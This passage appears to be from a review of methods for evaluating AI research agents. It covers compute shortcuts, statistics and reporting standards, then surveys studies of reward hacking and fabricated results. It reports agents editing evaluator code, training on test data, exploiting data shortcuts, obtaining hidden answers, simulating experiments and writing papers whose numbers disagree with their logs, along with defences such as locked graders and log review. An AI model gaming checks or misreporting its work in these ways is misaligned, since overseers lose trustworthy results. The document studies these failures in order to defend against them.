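The most common way to save money is to choose experiments that finish quickly. Chen and colleagues told agents to use part of a dataset if the whole was too large, and to avoid open models with more than 8 billion parameters. These limits make it possible to test many agents, but a method that wins in a small experiment might lose in a large one. The 25-minute training runs of Si, Yang and colleagues have the same weakness.

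Time limits also need enforcement. EXP-Bench's 40-minute limit was soft, and some agents exceeded it. The longest run, by Claude 3.5 Haiku in IterativeAgent, lasted 403 minutes, about ten times the limit. Such a run costs more than planned and gives one agent an advantage over those that stopped on time. A hard limit solves both problems, but an agent then needs to save its best result as it works, or it may end with nothing to submit.

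### Fewer tasks and fewer reruns

For people without enough computing to run all 75 competitions in MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues recommend a reduced set of 22, known as MLE-bench Lite. Three 24-hour attempts at each competition would take 1,584 GPU-hours on the reduced set, compared with 5,400 on the full one. The reduced set covers a narrower range of work, and its score is less precise because each competition counts for 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.3.

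The two scores can also differ widely if the subset is easier than the rest. For example, an agent that won medals in 60% of the subset's 22 competitions and 20% of the other 53 would score 32% on the full set. A reader who doesn't know which set the researchers used could mistake this gap for a difference between agents.

Even two scores on the same 22 competitions may not be comparable. Srikanth and colleagues run solutions without a GPU, cap spending at $5 and report the agent's average percentile among human competitors. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives each agent one H20 GPU for 24 hours and counts medals. It sensibly runs several rival agents itself for a controlled comparison and shows public leaderboard results only as context.

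Another way to save computing is to rerun only some of the submissions. Because execution took so long, Kon and colleagues reran only 235 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at EXP-Bench and 420 of o3-mini's.

A score that requires an attempt to pass every check needs far fewer reruns, because the grader can skip any attempt that the LLM judge has already failed on design, implementation or conclusion. About three of Claude's attempts and about six of o3-mini's passed all three of those checks. But skipping the rest leaves unknown how often their code runs and how many good attempts the judge wrongly rejected. Rerunning a random sample of the rejected attempts would help estimate how often their code runs, and having a person read the same sample would help identify wrongful rejections.

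### When a cheap test gives the wrong answer

Researchers often replace a measurement that takes a lot of computing with a proxy, one that takes less and should lead to the same conclusion. Srikanth and colleagues tested a proxy in September 2026 using GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as multiplying two matrices. Timing a kernel on its own is quick and takes little computing. But people usually write faster kernels to speed up a whole model, and that speedup takes longer to measure.

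The agents wrote kernels for tasks from KernelBench and saw only how fast each one ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the training programs of a language model and two kinds of image model, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and program. A combination counted as a failure if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup during training, or crashed.

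| Agent | Failures among 38 combinations |
|---|---|
| First version | 55% |
| Version after 47 rewriting steps | 39% |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 39% |

Even with the best of these agents, the low-compute test of kernels in isolation was badly wrong in about a third of cases. The true rate of misleading speedups is probably higher, because the 38 include kernels that showed no speedup in isolation and so couldn't fail. This also makes the improvement harder to interpret. The final agent's speedups may be misleading less often, or fewer of its kernels may look fast in isolation.

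Srikanth and colleagues call these failures reward hacking. Some may have an innocent cause, such as a training program whose inputs differ in size from those in the test. The cause hardly matters when choosing a proxy, because the isolated timing overstated the benefit either way. A sensible compromise is to use the quicker isolated test during the search and the real training program for the final score.

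### Predicting which experiment will win

An agent can often propose many more experiments than it has the computing power to run. *AI Research Preference Models*, published in August 2026, tests whether a language model can choose among them. The model receives the plans and code for two proposed solutions, along with the scores of earlier attempts, and predicts which solution will lead to the better result. It needs no special training.

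The researchers first tested this on 1,000 pairs of solutions from old runs, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better solution in 65% to 67% of pairs. A model that read the reasoning of all three before deciding reached 69%. The test left out pairs with almost equal results, so accuracy would be lower on a full range of choices.

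Small pilot experiments helped much more. When an agent could spend five minutes trying out the solutions on a GPU, accuracy rose to 78.5%. It reached 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours, so most of the benefit came from the first five minutes.

Pilots gave better predictions when they trained on all the data than when they trained on part of it. Testing each solution on several splits of the data didn't reliably help, because the pilots often ran out of time. Predictions got much worse when the pilot left out the learning rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation (the altered copies of training examples that help a model generalise). Solutions often depended on these details, so changing them made the comparison between solutions unfair.

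The researchers then added the predictions to an agent on the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 possible solutions, a knockout tournament picked one, and only the winner ran in full.

| How the agent chose | Normalised score after 24 hours | Time to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 hours |
| By predicting from the code and earlier scores | 0.711 | 14.9 hours |
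| By predicting after five-minute pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 hours |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 | Not comparable |

The two prediction methods matched the random agent in 38% and 35% less time. The last row is an upper limit that no real agent could reach within the budget, because its time includes only the winning run and not the other 14.

The savings are a little smaller in practice, because the clock also didn't count the time the language model spent on its predictions. For the method without pilots, that time was 40 minutes per 24-hour run, and including it lowers the score from 0.711 to 0.708.

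Time limits can also affect which method ranks higher. The method with pilots starts slowly because it spends part of its time on small experiments. It took longer to reach 0.684 but was ahead after 24 hours. A 15-hour limit would have reversed the ranking of the two methods.

The predictions are still too inaccurate to replace the experiments. A tournament of 15 has four rounds. If the best solution had a 69% chance of winning each round, it would win the tournament about 23% of the time (0.69⁴). At 78.5%, it would win about 38% of the time. Both are far better than the 7% from picking at random, so the method is useful for an agent that will run the winner anyway. A grader that used the same predictions as scores would get about three in ten comparisons wrong, and it would again be judging research by reading the work instead of running it.

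### What a few runs can establish

ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 attempts, or 6.7%. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are compatible with that result. For one success in 15, its lower limit L and upper limit U satisfy

1 − (1 − L)¹⁵ = 0.025

(1 − U)¹⁵ + 15U(1 − U)¹⁴ = 0.025.

The first equation gives the success rate at which the chance of one or more successes is 2.5%, and the second gives the rate at which the chance of at most one success is 2.5%. The solutions are about 0.2% and 32%, so the agent might succeed almost never or nearly a third of the time. Ten successes in 150 attempts would give the same 6.7% rate with an interval of about 3% to 12%, but would take ten times as much computing.

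Even the wide interval is too optimistic, because it treats the attempts as independent. ResearchGym's 15 attempts were three at each of five tasks, and a task that defeats an agent once will probably defeat it again. If T is the number of tasks and R the number of attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

√(a²/T + b²/(T × R)),

where a is the spread in difficulty between tasks and b is the spread between attempts at the same task. Suppose a is 30 points and b is 20, and there is money for 60 attempts. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks give a standard error of 7.2 points, while one attempt at each of 60 tasks gives 4.7.

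More tasks are usually better than more repeats for estimating how well one agent would do on new problems, but building them can take hours of expert work. Repeats are more valuable when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

With few repeats, a small difference between agents can be hard to distinguish from chance. In Srikanth and colleagues' results on MLE-bench Lite, with three attempts per competition, their final agent had an average percentile of 72.2 and the agent developed by people had 70.8. The standard errors were 1.1 and 0.7 points, so the difference is about as large as its standard error. On programming contests, with ten attempts per problem, the final agent scored 1,790 and the agent developed by people scored 1,511, a difference many times larger than its standard error.

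The study's most interesting question was whether an agent that had improved itself was also better at improving other agents. The researchers ran three long searches with an improved agent in charge and three with the human-developed one. The final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and the individual runs varied too much to say which agent was better. More runs would have been prohibitively expensive, so the cost of repeats limited this question more than any other in the study.

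Small gains are hard to establish even with a large computing budget. *AI Research Preference Models* used ten repeats on each of its 20 tasks, which took 4,800 GPU-hours for each version of the agent. A randomly chosen run with predictions beat a randomly chosen run without them about 59% of the time, but the confidence intervals extended down to 50.7% without pilots and 50.2% with them, barely above an even chance.

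### What a report has to state

Readers can allow for all these choices only if researchers describe them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two published scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The scores came from different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't decide which to cite.

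A May 2026 audit checked the papers behind eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents, such as HumanEval. It scored five kinds of information as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. According to the audit, none of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment.

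| Kind of information | What a report should state | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, number of tasks and version of the grader | Mistaking a score on 22 competitions for one on 75 |
| Agent and environment | Scaffold version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and a fingerprint of the container | Comparing two scaffolds as if they were two models |
| Model settings | Exact model, settings, date, and number of attempts and how they produce the score | Comparing a single attempt with the best of eight |
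| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, and dollars at a stated price | Crediting a better method for what came from a larger budget |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type | Confusing crashes with wrong answers |

The fingerprint is a code calculated from the container's contents. An ordinary version label isn't enough, because someone can later attach it to different software. The date matters because a company can similarly change the model behind a name without telling its users.

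The audit is a small pilot. One person scored each paper once, and several scores were close calls. AgentBench, for instance, got a zero for cost although its paper gives the approximate number of model calls. MLE-bench, the only benchmark of machine-learning work among the eight, scored 0.30, but the auditor worked from its abstract and the notes in its code repository and may have missed details in the full paper. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that they measured openness, and that a badly documented experiment may still have been a careful one.

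Their standard for cost is too lenient for research agents. A paper gets full marks if it states any one of token counts, dollars or running time, and their template has no entry for GPUs. EXP-Bench would get full marks even though its dollar figures leave out computing. A report on a research agent should also give the type and number of GPUs, how many hours the experiments and the grading each took, and how many submissions the grader reran and how it chose them.

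## Keeping agents from gaming the score

An agent can raise its score without doing what the score should measure, which researchers call reward hacking. A score can therefore be misleading even when the report lists every setting and every dollar spent. Reward hacking differs from inventing a result because a real run produced the number.

### Three ways to get a misleading number

Suppose an agent has to train a program that recognises a disease in X-rays, and its score is the program's accuracy on a test set. It could reach a misleading 99% in three ways:

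- **Changing the evaluator.** The agent edits the script that calculates accuracy, so the script reports more than the program achieved.
- **Training on test data.** The program has already seen the test images with their correct answers and remembers them.
- **Exploiting a flaw in the task.** Some patients have X-rays in both the training set and the test set, so the program can recognise the patient instead of the disease.

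The reported accuracy is wrong if the agent edits the evaluator. If test images leak into the training data, or the same patients appear in both sets, the accuracy is correct for this test set, but the program would do worse on new patients.

### Locking the evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures how often agents tamper with the evaluator or use test data in training. Each run starts with a fresh folder containing a training script, an evaluation script and the data. The agent proposes edits, and the benchmark applies them, then trains and evaluates the model. The benchmark also logs which files the training script opens and checks whether the evaluation script has changed.

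Locking the evaluator means calculating the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code, stored outside the agent's folder. The agent can edit its own copy, but the edits don't affect the score. A separate defence stops the training script from opening the test data.

Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that always tried both kinds of cheating. The outcome was the same in all 120 runs of each setting, with both models.

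| Setting | Tampering with the evaluator | Using test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Evaluator locked | Fails | Succeeds |
| Test data blocked during training | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both defences | Fails | Fails |

Agents were then told to improve the score, with no mention of cheating. They tried to change the evaluator in about half of the runs, and the logs showed no attempt to use test data. With the evaluator locked, none of the changes affected the score. The median run took 25–31% longer, partly because of the extra trusted checks. When the agent changed nothing, both defences together added about 2% to the run time.

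The figure of one half is weak evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, both far weaker than the frontier models of 2026. The three tasks were also small: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in tiny pictures, and classifying sentences as positive or negative.

The study counts any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt to game the score, even a harmless one. It reports no false alarms, but its control runs included no edits, so they couldn't show how often an innocent edit would trigger one. The rate also combines two versions of the agent that did equal numbers of runs. A rate of one half with both models could mean that one version nearly always edited the script and the other almost never did. These problems don't affect the results on locking, because a clean copy of the evaluator works the same way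 whatever the agent's reasons are.

### Optional shortcuts in the data

A locked evaluator wouldn't detect that the same patients appear in both sets of X-rays. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) tested how often agents exploit flaws of this kind. It used three artificial prediction tasks, each with a table of 50 numeric columns and a planted shortcut. The agent repeatedly edits a program and sees the program's score on a public test set. A held-out test set, hidden from the agent, lacks the shortcut.

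In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as one user or one device. The value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where x is the row's 50 numbers, β is a fixed set of weights, and b is an offset that belongs to the source and has nothing to do with x. The weighted numbers account for about 40% of the variance in y, the offset for another 40% and the noise for 20%. An honest program can learn only the weights, so its typical error is √(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.77 standard deviations of y.

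But every source in the public test set also has four rows in the training set. A program can easily estimate a source's offset by averaging those four values, which lowers its error to about √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.50. This doesn't work on the held-out set, where all the sources are new and have no training rows to average.

The second task's training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so a program that doesn't cheat can beat 50% accuracy only by luck. The danger there is that an agent can score many programs and keep the best result. The best of 50 programs that guess at random would typically score about 75% on the 20 public test rows of the smallest version, but only about 51% on the 20,000 rows of the largest.

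Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. In half of the runs, an added validity rule forbade gains that depend on leakage, duplication or overlap between sources, and required agents to discard any such result. Two LLM judges read the code and logs, compared the public and held-out scores, and labeled each submission as reward hacking or not.

| Model | Reward hacking without the rule | Reward hacking with the rule |
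|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Over both conditions, the rate was 57.1%. It was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with random labels. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In runs where it logged at least one, its rate was 46.8%. Most of these models now have successors, but there seem to be no scores for the successors yet.

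### What the instructions changed

The validity rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4 improved by 24.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.9, but no other change was statistically significant.

Not all of the behaviour without the rule was clearly cheating. The basic instructions told agents to get the best score and not to use the test answers except through the evaluator. Averaging the training rows from one source breaks neither instruction. The sample log in the instructions even includes an experiment based on much the same idea, "try target mean by group", although it is marked as discarded. The rule removes this ambiguity by naming the forbidden shortcuts, so the 54.0% with the rule is better evidence of agents ignoring instructions than the 60.2% without it.

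The rule did change how agents described their work. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent openly questioned whether its method was valid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, but the agents still submitted it. Asking agents to label every experiment as valid or invalid didn't help either. Among runs that logged an experiment, 56.3% involved reward hacking with this request and 55.6% without it.

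The judges' verdicts seem reliable enough for these comparisons. A third model from a different family put the overall rate at 59.5%. On 25 cases with clear human labels, chosen mainly for their difficulty, each judge agreed with the human on 19. The judges disagreed most about the task with random labels, where they had to decide how large a gain luck could produce.

### Broken rules in realistic training

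Planted shortcuts make reward hacking easy to measure, but real tasks are messier. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, one H100 GPU, and ten hours to train the model to do as well as possible on a target benchmark. The agent could search the whole internet for data and methods.

The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the evaluator and starting from a different model. They grew out of earlier trials with simpler instructions, in which one agent changed the evaluation code and another downloaded a finished model instead of training its own. An LLM judge now reviews the code from each run. If it finds a forbidden model or test data in the training set, the run gets the score of the untrained model.

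In a later round of tests, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 of them in 84 runs, and it also had the highest average score, 23.2%. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. That may be true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The raw counts also exaggerate the difference between Opus and two other flagged agents, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which did only a third as many runs.

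Some violations may have been mistakes. One public dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. In another run, the same model wrote after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, then did so around the seventh hour. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had dropped out of the model's context. A technical restriction, such as an access key that works only inside the grader, would have stayed in force for all ten hours.

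Written rules can still help when they name the likely violations. Prasad and colleagues ran PostTrainBench without its specific prohibitions, and agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules. The runs used different models and time limits, so this is only weak evidence. According to Prasad and colleagues, the organisation that built RE-Bench similarly reported in 2025 that instructions reduced reward hacking only in narrow settings. It also reported that frontier models had altered evaluation code while the code was running.

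### One set of runs, three results

When a reviewer finds a run that broke the rules, someone has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) showed in June how much this decision can matter. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

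| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this rule puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the runs in which it cheated as successes raises the estimate more than twentyfold.

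In an invented example, an agent attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on six, and of the other four it solves two and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the six runs are left out and 80% if they count as successes. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the agent's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and well within it under the third.

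Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent delivers valid work, but it underrates an agent that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the agent can raise its score by any means. Discarding the runs skews the sample by removing the tasks on which the agent cheated most. METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

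METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It also warns that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### What each defence costs

No single defence covers all of these cases, and each has a price.

| Design choice | What it prevents or detects | Price | What can still go wrong |
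|---|---|---|---|
| A grader outside the agent's reach | Changes to the evaluator | Extra computing, and a fixed format for submissions | Test data in training, flawed tasks |
| Hidden test data | Direct use of the test answers | New data, or less data for training | The hidden data may share the flaw |
| Limited network access | Downloaded answers and finished models | Less realistic research | The model may have memorised the answers |
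| Log review | Violations that no barrier stopped | Tokens and expert time | Missed cases and false alarms |
| A stated rule for invalid runs | Choosing the rule after seeing the scores | Almost nothing | It detects nothing by itself |

The grader is the easiest of these to justify. The 25–31% overhead comes from small tasks, where scoring probably takes up much of the run. If training takes ten hours and scoring takes ten minutes, scoring once more adds less than 2%.

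The held-out sets in BaitBench exposed the shortcuts because they contained new sources and no near-copies. If they had been a random fifth of the same table, averaging by source would have worked on them too. Builders of real benchmarks don't know all the flaws in their data, but they can split it by patient, hospital or date to remove the most likely ones. They can also give agents a separate validation set for feedback and use the hidden set only once, which prevents the kind of overfitting possible with the coin flips.

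How far to restrict the network depends on the task. Prime Intellect could cut its agents off completely because the optimizer track requires no outside data. In PostTrainBench, finding data is part of the job, so a complete ban would change what the benchmark measures. ResearchGym compromises with a date limit and a list of blocked addresses, which somebody has to keep complete.

Log review, which EXP-Bench's monitor also performs, can catch unexpected violations, but even a fairly accurate reviewer wrongly flags many runs when most are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs break the rules, and the reviewer catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It flags 80 dishonest runs and 45 honest ones, so 36% of the flagged runs are honest. A person should check the flagged runs before anyone changes their scores.

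When agents have exploited a flaw in a task, it is best to fix the task and rerun every agent, since this shows what they can do without the shortcut. Reruns can be expensive. One pass through PostTrainBench's 28 combinations of model and benchmark costs up to about $1,600 with Claude Opus 4.6, including the GPU. If a rerun costs too much, researchers can publish the result under all three rules, as METR did, and state how many runs they flagged on each task.

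## Checking that reported results came from real runs

An agent can also report an experiment that never took place. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Code's results came from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of MLR-Bench's ten experiments, although its instructions included "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data."

### From a failed run to a finished paper

Chen and colleagues traced one of these papers back through the agent's logs. After trying and failing to run the experiment, the agent wrote code that produced simulated results, then presented them as findings in the paper. A human reviewer became suspicious because the paper's R² scores, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model explains, were unrealistic. The LLM judge found the cause by reading the code.

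Such cases often began with an ordinary problem, such as a crash or a missing library. The instructions may have made matters worse. They required a script that runs without errors, a comparison with every baseline, and figures that aren't empty, but included no guidance on what to do if the agent couldn't complete the experiment. Simulated results meet all of those requirements and break only the rule against fake data.

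A language model then writes the paper from a summary of the results. Its instructions forbid fake figures, but it may be unable to detect that the numbers in the summary are simulated, so the paper can match the summary exactly even though nobody ran the experiment.

Peer review could create the same pressure later. If a reviewer asks for another comparison and the agent can edit the text but not run code, it can satisfy the request only by inventing a result. An agent that responds to reviews needs either a way to run new experiments or permission to say that it didn't run them.

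### What eight out of ten can establish

Eight out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 97%, and even that interval assumes the ten hand-picked tasks are a random sample. All the experiments came from a single agent, and the count relies on the LLM judge. Human reviewers also noticed some suspicious results, such as a random baseline that scored 0.65 when chance should give about 0.5, but they mostly read the papers rather than the code and found fewer cases.

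A follow-up analysis covered papers by MLR-Agent and AI Scientist V2 on the same ten tasks. It counted four types of error:

- **Faked results:** the paper reports invented data or the outcome of an experiment that never happened.
- **Hallucinated methodology:** the paper describes a technique that the code doesn't use, such as reinforcement learning.
- **Incorrect citations:** a reference is wrong or doesn't exist.
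- **Mathematical errors:** an equation or derivation is wrong.

Faked results and hallucinated methodology each appeared in more than half of each agent's papers, and almost all of AI Scientist V2's papers had both, so the problem was not specific to Claude Code. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited work that doesn't exist, while mathematical errors were rare. Two LLM judges searched for the errors, and people checked the evidence the judges found. The human check should remove most false alarms, but the counts omit any errors that both judges missed.

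Chen and colleagues suspect that agents often propose projects they can't carry out. For instance, an agent with no users to test TrustPath on has to change the plan, admit that it can't test the idea, or make up the data.

### Papers that look better without their files

A reader who sees only the paper can easily miss these problems. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, 39 each, using a simple scaffold called ResearchArena. An automated reviewer first scored each paper from the manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and result files. Finally, two members of the team inspected each paper and its files.

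| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with the files | Papers that disagree with their files | Papers with made-up or incorrect references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the papers, Claude Code led Codex by 0.52 points and scored between the rejected and accepted human papers from ICLR 2025, which averaged 5.34 and 5.59. When reviewers also had the files, its lead shrank to 0.09. The files may not explain the whole change, because the two rounds also used different reviewers and criteria. Having the same reviewers score each paper with and without its files would isolate the effect of the files.

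The automated reviewer is also weak at judging papers in general. Its scores for accepted and rejected human-written papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52.

Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as disagreeing with its files if a reported number differed from the results or if a setting in the text differed from the code. A disagreement therefore doesn't always mean that the agent invented something, though some of Kimi Code's papers did contain invented results or baselines that it had never run.

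Codex had a low rate partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called its papers pilot studies. The team judged 41% of Codex's papers to have too little experimental evidence. Despite its more ambitious plans, Kimi Code spent the least time on its projects, and 82% of its papers had too little evidence.

### When agents know the rules in advance

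*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested newer agents on harder research. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 papers. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to let them review and improve their work.

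The instructions listed the integrity rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace back to an entry in the logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each paper four times. Each paper had about 18 rules on average, and it failed the integrity check if it broke any of them. 114 papers failed, many for several reasons.

| Violation | Papers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 |
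| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| A comparison or conclusion is misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The paper presents hard-coded results as computed | 2 |

These violations vary widely in seriousness. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, analysed the judge's verdicts and found one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Both statements are false, but much less serious than inventing an experiment.

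An agent can also make a false claim because its own checks are poor. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of functions at two settings, but its launch script left out one setting. The agent then built a completion checker from the script's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 projects by hand and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

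Only three agents passed the integrity check on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The older Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied 65% of the individual rules, compared with 90% for Opus 5.5. Both models had the same tasks and judge, so the difference is better evidence of improvement than any comparison between benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra's result needs more caution because it judged its own papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers. Opus passed 12 of them and Astra had passed 6, but both judges found the fewest violations in papers by OpenAI's models, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models.

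### Real numbers in the wrong place

A wrong number in a paper may be a fabricated result, which no run of the experiment produced, or a misattributed one, which comes from a different experiment, metric or run. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. After they removed settings and other numbers that weren't results, 211 remained:

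- 158 came from the result that the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only as something else.
- 6 had no source in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed somewhere in the files. Adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample lowers the share to 81%. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to a baseline. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one seed as an average over several.

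Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that unsupported numbers are mostly misattributed, but their control test makes this less certain. They deliberately made reported numbers wrong by slightly changing the last digits, and about 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match and would probably end up among the 47. For example, one paper's figure of 1.57 for the overhead of a quantum circuit matched only a log line about a step that took 1.57 seconds.

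Some of the 47 are probably invented numbers that match by chance. The case for misattribution is more convincing for 0.9992, because it has four digits and belongs to a closely related run. Repeating the count with only long numbers would give a better estimate. The six numbers without a source are also ambiguous, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier publication.

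### Checking the label as well as the value

Because so many numbers match by chance, searching the files for a reported value is a poor test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label of each matching entry. The score for an entry is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

where C is the set of relevant words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file name. The numerator counts the words they share, and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in both. If C has five words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

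The program certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats the scores of up to ten nearby values. For 0.4583, those values run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. This comparison guards against files where almost any number could be matched to a plausible label.

The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. But it certified only about half of the supported numbers in the sample, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct. In a separate set of papers used for a final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were supported.

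Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, accepted 95% of the supported numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. Both methods accepted 52 of the numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune any of the methods, and 51 of those were supported. It would be sensible to accept a number when both methods do and have a person check the rest.

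The program's results also cast doubt on judges that check only a few numbers. It certified 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers but only 14% of Opus 5.5's, although the two models had similar integrity scores. The integrity judge applied only two or three traceability rules per paper, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because they didn't label enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

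### Why the two problems need different remedies

Misattribution happens when the model copies numbers from the result files into the paper. A program can prevent much of it by inserting each number from a file that labels it by method, dataset, metric and seed. The model then writes the text without retyping any results.

This wouldn't prevent fabrication, because the program would copy invented values too. In the HEAL task in EXP-Bench, for instance, Claude Code's second script put fixed accuracy figures into neatly organised result files. To detect this, a grader needs a record of the runs that the agent can't edit. The environment can log every command, when it started and ended, and what it printed, and store the log outside the agent's workspace. Keeping the evaluator outside the workspace also protects it from tampering.

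An author can correct a misattributed number from the existing files, although the correction may change the conclusion. Correcting a fabricated result requires running the experiment.

Instructions alone weren't enough in MLR-Bench or *Into the Unknown*. They may still have helped, but neither study ran the same agents without them, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

### Four rates that measure different things

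It is tempting to put these findings in order of date and look for a trend. The table shows why that doesn't work.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Experiments with synthetic or placeholder results | 10 experiments | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Papers that disagree with their files | 39 papers per agent | 5%, 31% and 77% |
| Lee and colleagues | Papers with at least one integrity violation | 135 papers | 84% |
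| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Unsupported numbers whose value exists in the files | 53 numbers | 89% |

The 80% and the 84% aren't directly comparable, because a paper that overstates its number of seeds by one can count towards the 84% but not the 80%. The 89% covers only numbers already known to be unsupported. About a quarter of the 211 numbers were unsupported, but that isn't a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately included many numbers that their program had certified. Their data also comes from *Into the Unknown*, so the last two rows aren't independent.

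Measuring progress fairly would require giving old and new agents the same tasks and checks. The ten MLR-Bench tasks would be a reasonable start, as long as people also checked every experiment the judge flagged.

### Tracing a number to its run

The methods in these studies suggest a procedure for checking a paper by an agent:

1. Choose a number and write down what it claims to be, including the method, the data, the metric and any averaging over seeds.
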